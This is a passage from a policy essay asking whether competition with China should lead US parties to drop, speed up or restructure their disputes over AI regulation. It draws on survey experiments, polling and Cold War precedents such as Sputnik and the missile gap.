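Reading a few paragraphs on a screen is a much weaker stimulus than years of rivalry. A defender of the theory could also say that no recent threat has matched the Soviet Union. Myrick replies that scholars can't use the Soviet case both to invent the theory and to test it. The closest recent equivalent to the Soviet threat is the aftermath of September 2001, which united the parties for a while, but within two years both of her measures of division were at record highs.

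Yeung and Xu, in *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* (2025), repeated the experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans and added a warning from President Biden. Who gave the warning mattered much less this time. In every case, support rose in both parties for measures such as higher military spending, less trade with China, and financial support for American companies in strategic industries. The gap between the parties stayed about the same, as did their dislike of each other. Yeung and Xu think the result differs from Myrick's because the parties largely agreed about China by then.

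The results of both experiments fit the record in Congress, where warnings about China helped efforts to limit chip sales more than efforts to override state AI laws. But neither experiment included questions about rules for American AI companies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What voters say when a poll mentions China

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. In RAND's spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at six or more out of ten, and the same share rated their concern about a Chinese lead at six or more (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China, so RAND infers that the worry is about China in general, not about AI. In June 2026, 22% of the 3,488 adults surveyed by the Pew Research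 Center (2026) considered American leadership not too important or not at all important.

Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in its April 2026 survey, when forced to choose, preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans opposed regulation more than Democrats and independents did. An earlier poll covered by TIME also found that large majorities in both parties were sceptical of racing China without rules at home.

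These answers are consistent with each other. Someone who gives them accepts the second premise of the China argument, that it matters who leads, and rejects the fourth, that delay does more harm than the rules prevent.

The parties also differ less about AI than about many other subjects. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, a Cobb County Courier article by the researchers who ran the poll, reports that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans support strict regulation. The researchers found no significant effect of party once they accounted for ideology, age and other characteristics. But much of the difference between the parties is ideological, so the 12-point gap still matters in an election.

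A forced choice shows what people prefer when a pollster tells them what they would give up. In a real campaign, opponents of regulation would say it meant losing to China, and supporters would say it meant a delay of three days. To measure how many people change their minds when China is mentioned, a pollster would have to ask two random groups the same question about regulation and mention China to only one. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which describes an early experiment with messages about an arms race, concluded that warning people of its dangers requires explaining the trade-offs between policies. Many people may not connect the arms race to those trade-offs by themselves.

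### Three disputes from the Cold War

Sputnik is the best example of a rival helping Americans to agree. Before the Soviet Union launched it in October 1957, federal aid to schools had been stalled in Congress for years. Southern members feared that the money would come with orders to desegregate, as many northern members wanted. Others argued over aid to Catholic schools or opposed any federal role in education. Less than a year after the launch, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships, and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

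The act's sponsors had been working on the idea before Sputnik, and the satellite helped them win votes. But they succeeded partly by avoiding old disputes. They focused on subjects useful for defence, banned federal control of what schools taught, and left segregation alone. Congress did not pass broad aid to schools until 1965, after the Civil Rights Act had barred federal money for programmes that discriminated by race.

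The education act also reflected some of the intolerance Simmel described. It required students who took its loans to sign a statement that they did not support subversive organisations. Several universities withdrew from the programme in protest, and Congress repealed the requirement in 1962.

The missile gap did not unite the parties. Democrats used the supposed Soviet lead against a Republican administration, and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. President Eisenhower had photographs from secret spy flights that gave him good reason to doubt the gap, but he could not publish them without exposing the flights. Voters therefore did not see the best evidence against it. In February 1961, soon after Kennedy took office, his defense secretary told reporters that there was no gap. The new administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, far more than it needed to match the handful of long-range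 missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961.

Rivalry with the Soviet Union made the domestic dispute over civil rights more urgent. The legal historian Mary Dudziak argues in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) that segregation embarrassed the United States abroad, because Soviet propaganda used it to win over people in Africa and Asia. In December 1952, in the school segregation cases that became *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial discrimination was helping Communist propaganda. When Eisenhower sent troops to enforce desegregation in Little Rock in September 1957, he told the public that the country's enemies were gloating.

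The rivalry also restricted the debate. Segregationists called the civil rights movement a Communist plot, and the State Department took away the passport of the singer Paul Robeson, who had criticised American racism while abroad. Dudziak thinks the Cold War encouraged reforms that improved the country's image and discouraged more radical demands. Its influence is hard to weigh against that of the movement's own marches, boycotts and lawsuits, and the Court's opinion in *Brown* does not mention foreign affairs.

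Something similar could happen with AI. In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) contrasts this with the Chinese ambassador's call the same week for a global framework for governing AI. If other governments came to see China as the more responsible power, an American official could use the rivalry as a reason to adopt safety rules. As in the 1950s, though, the official might settle for rules that only looked good abroad.

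### The case for closing ranks

A good decision can come too late. Suppose another month of argument would reduce the chance of choosing the wrong rule from 30% to 25%. The delay is justified only if a twentieth of the harm from a wrong choice is greater than the harm from waiting. Near the end of a long debate, when everyone has heard the evidence, another month may barely reduce the chance of a mistake.

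But the harm from waiting depends on what the dispute is holding up. A new power line can't carry electricity until the dispute over its permits is settled. Companies, however, keep building models while Congress argues about a safety law, so a long argument doesn't slow them down and may even suit people who want to go faster. If AI is advancing quickly and the dangers are serious, limited time is a reason to pass a safety law soon.

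Unity also makes a country's promises more believable. Myrick says in Democracy Works' *How America's political divides affect foreign policy* (2026) that swings from one administration to the next make foreign policy unstable. China would have little reason to slow its AI development in return for an American promise that the next president might break. Simmel noticed the same thing in German labour disputes. Workers saw an advantage in facing well-organised employers, even though such employers were stronger opponents, because only an organisation could make an agreement that individual employers would not soon undermine.

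This is a reason for the parties to reach agreement, which is harder than getting one side to stop objecting. If opponents of a policy give way because of China but still think the policy is wrong, they may reverse it when they next win an election. A treaty also needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which almost always requires support from both parties.

China's ability to concentrate resources is the other main reason for unity. In The Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang, a research fellow at the Hoover Institution, calls the United States a "lawyerly society" and China an "engineering state". Since 2020 China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, compared with about 200 in the United States. China has 39 nuclear power plants under construction, while the United States has none. If AI progress comes to depend mostly on building power stations and data centres, a country that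 spends years in court over each one will be at a serious disadvantage.

### What central direction costs China

Wang used to think China was better placed to win in the long run, but he has changed his mind over the past year. The main reason is the growing gap in compute, which he blames partly on Beijing. The Chinese government discourages its companies from buying Nvidia's chips because it wants them to use domestic ones. He expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. A single authority can help its chip industry at the expense of its AI companies, and the companies can do little about it.

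The heads of Chinese AI companies also have to fear the state. They have known since 2020, when Beijing cracked down on Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, that the same could happen to them. Wang points out that the United States has a dozen companies worth more than a trillion dollars, while China has none. He attributes this partly to the Communist Party's hostility to business, and gives American lawyers some credit for protecting inventions and fortunes. The American legal system reassures investors, though it also delays the building of power lines.

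China does not act as a single body either. In *Techno-Federalism* (2025), the legal scholar Jason Wu argues that central governments, local governments and technology companies all shape AI policy in both countries. American states write most of the laws that affect AI. China is more centralised, but its local governments carry out national policy and experiment with their own versions, and the central government decides which experiments to spread. Wu finds that companies in both countries take advantage of local protectionism and differences between jurisdictions.

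This arrangement creates its own waste. In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained that provinces kept proposing the same projects in AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and asked whether every province needed them. Local officials compete for growth and Beijing's approval, so many of them back whatever industry the central government has just praised.

Wu says one group in Washington believes that the United States must "become China to beat China". His account suggests that this group's picture of China is too simple. If Congress stopped all state experiments with AI rules, it would give up a method that China itself relies on. The two systems still differ greatly, because an American state can pass a law that the president opposes and defend it in court, while a Chinese province can experiment only as long as Beijing permits.

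### The case for continuing to argue

Open dispute helps a country find its mistakes. Coser wrote that a rigid society which suppresses conflict "smother[s] a useful warning signal" and makes a catastrophic breakdown more likely. The missile gap shows that a democracy can also lose this signal when people who doubt an alarm cannot share their evidence. The same risk exists with AI. Transformer argues that the race story may rest on misconceptions about what China is trying to do. If officials treat questions about how far behind China is as disloyal, they are less likely to notice when China's position changes.

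A dispute does not automatically expose errors, because people can argue for years without looking at any evidence, as the missile gap also shows. Coser distinguished conflicts over a specific result from conflicts that mainly release tension. In the first kind, the parties can stop fighting if they find a better way to get the result. In the second, almost any opponent will do. Congress can learn something from a hearing on how many chips reach China, but probably not from a shouting match about who is softer on China.

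Argument also helps to keep the public's consent, which AI companies need more than they once did. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. Wang notes that in November 2026, candidates who used anger at data centres won races for the Senate or governor in states including Texas and Ohio. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Telling such voters that China would benefit from their objections does nothing to lower their electricity bills. A company that loses a town's consent may also lose the site, which would delay it far longer than a public hearing would have.

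The last argument for open dispute is that restricting it weakens the case for competing with China. Most people who want the United States to lead say a democracy will use powerful AI better than a dictatorship would, and that reason is weaker if the country stops its legislatures, courts and voters from deciding how to use AI. It still has some force, since the United States could restrict argument a good deal and remain much freer than China. Democracies have also limited dissent in wartime and later lifted the limits, but wars usually end, and nobody can say when the AI race would be over.

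In *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (2026), Myrick discusses her book on the advantages democracies have in foreign policy, and she thinks extreme partisanship erodes those advantages. On that view, the United States would lose something by silencing its disputes, but it also loses something when each party opposes whatever the other proposes.

### Drop the dispute, settle it sooner, or conduct it better

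A rival can be a reason for three different responses, and people who make the China argument often move between them.

Dropping a dispute makes sense if the delay it causes does more harm than losing would do to the side that gives way. It also makes sense if the quarrel is wasteful whichever side is right, as with the Pentagon's attempt to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products even in civilian work. In an emergency, people may have to postpone a dispute worth having. If hackers were using an AI model to shut down the power grid, officials should block the model first and argue about their legal authority afterwards. In each case, anyone who calls for setting the dispute aside still has to say who should yield.

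Settling a dispute sooner makes sense when uncertainty hurts both sides more than continuing the dispute could help them. Companies and state regulators might both prefer one definition of an AI incident to several years of argument over the best one. Congress could also pass the parts of a bill it agrees on, as it did after Sputnik. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan both supported audits and safety plans for the largest AI developers, but they disagreed about how far to override state laws. Congress could enact those duties now and address the state laws later. But some companies accept federal duties mainly in exchange for preemption of state laws, so splitting the bill might lose their support for both parts.

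Better rules for a dispute make sense when the disagreement is real and new evidence keeps arriving. Many disputes over AI safety fit this description, because each new model changes what people know about the risks and about China's progress. Congress could give a safety law an expiry date, so that legislators had to review the evidence again after two or three years. It could also let members of both parties see classified estimates of Chinese AI, which would reduce the chance of another missile gap. Myrick's experiment suggests that such estimates should come from nonpartisan experts rather than the president.

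Congress has designed rules of this kind before. Between 1988 and 2005 it closed military bases by having an independent commission draw up a list, which took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list. Members still argued about it, but they could not hold it up for years to save one base. The method works best when most people accept the goal but each wants the burden to fall on somebody else. It therefore suits the siting of power lines better than a dispute over autonomous weapons, where people disagree about the goal itself.

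A new House group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, is trying a more modest improvement. Two Democrats and a Republican became its co-chairs in November 2026. The caucus aims to curb the dangers of AI without giving up American leadership, and it plans to investigate the causes of AI failures quickly and report them to Congress. Its members will still disagree about how strict the rules should be, but they may start from the same account of what went wrong.
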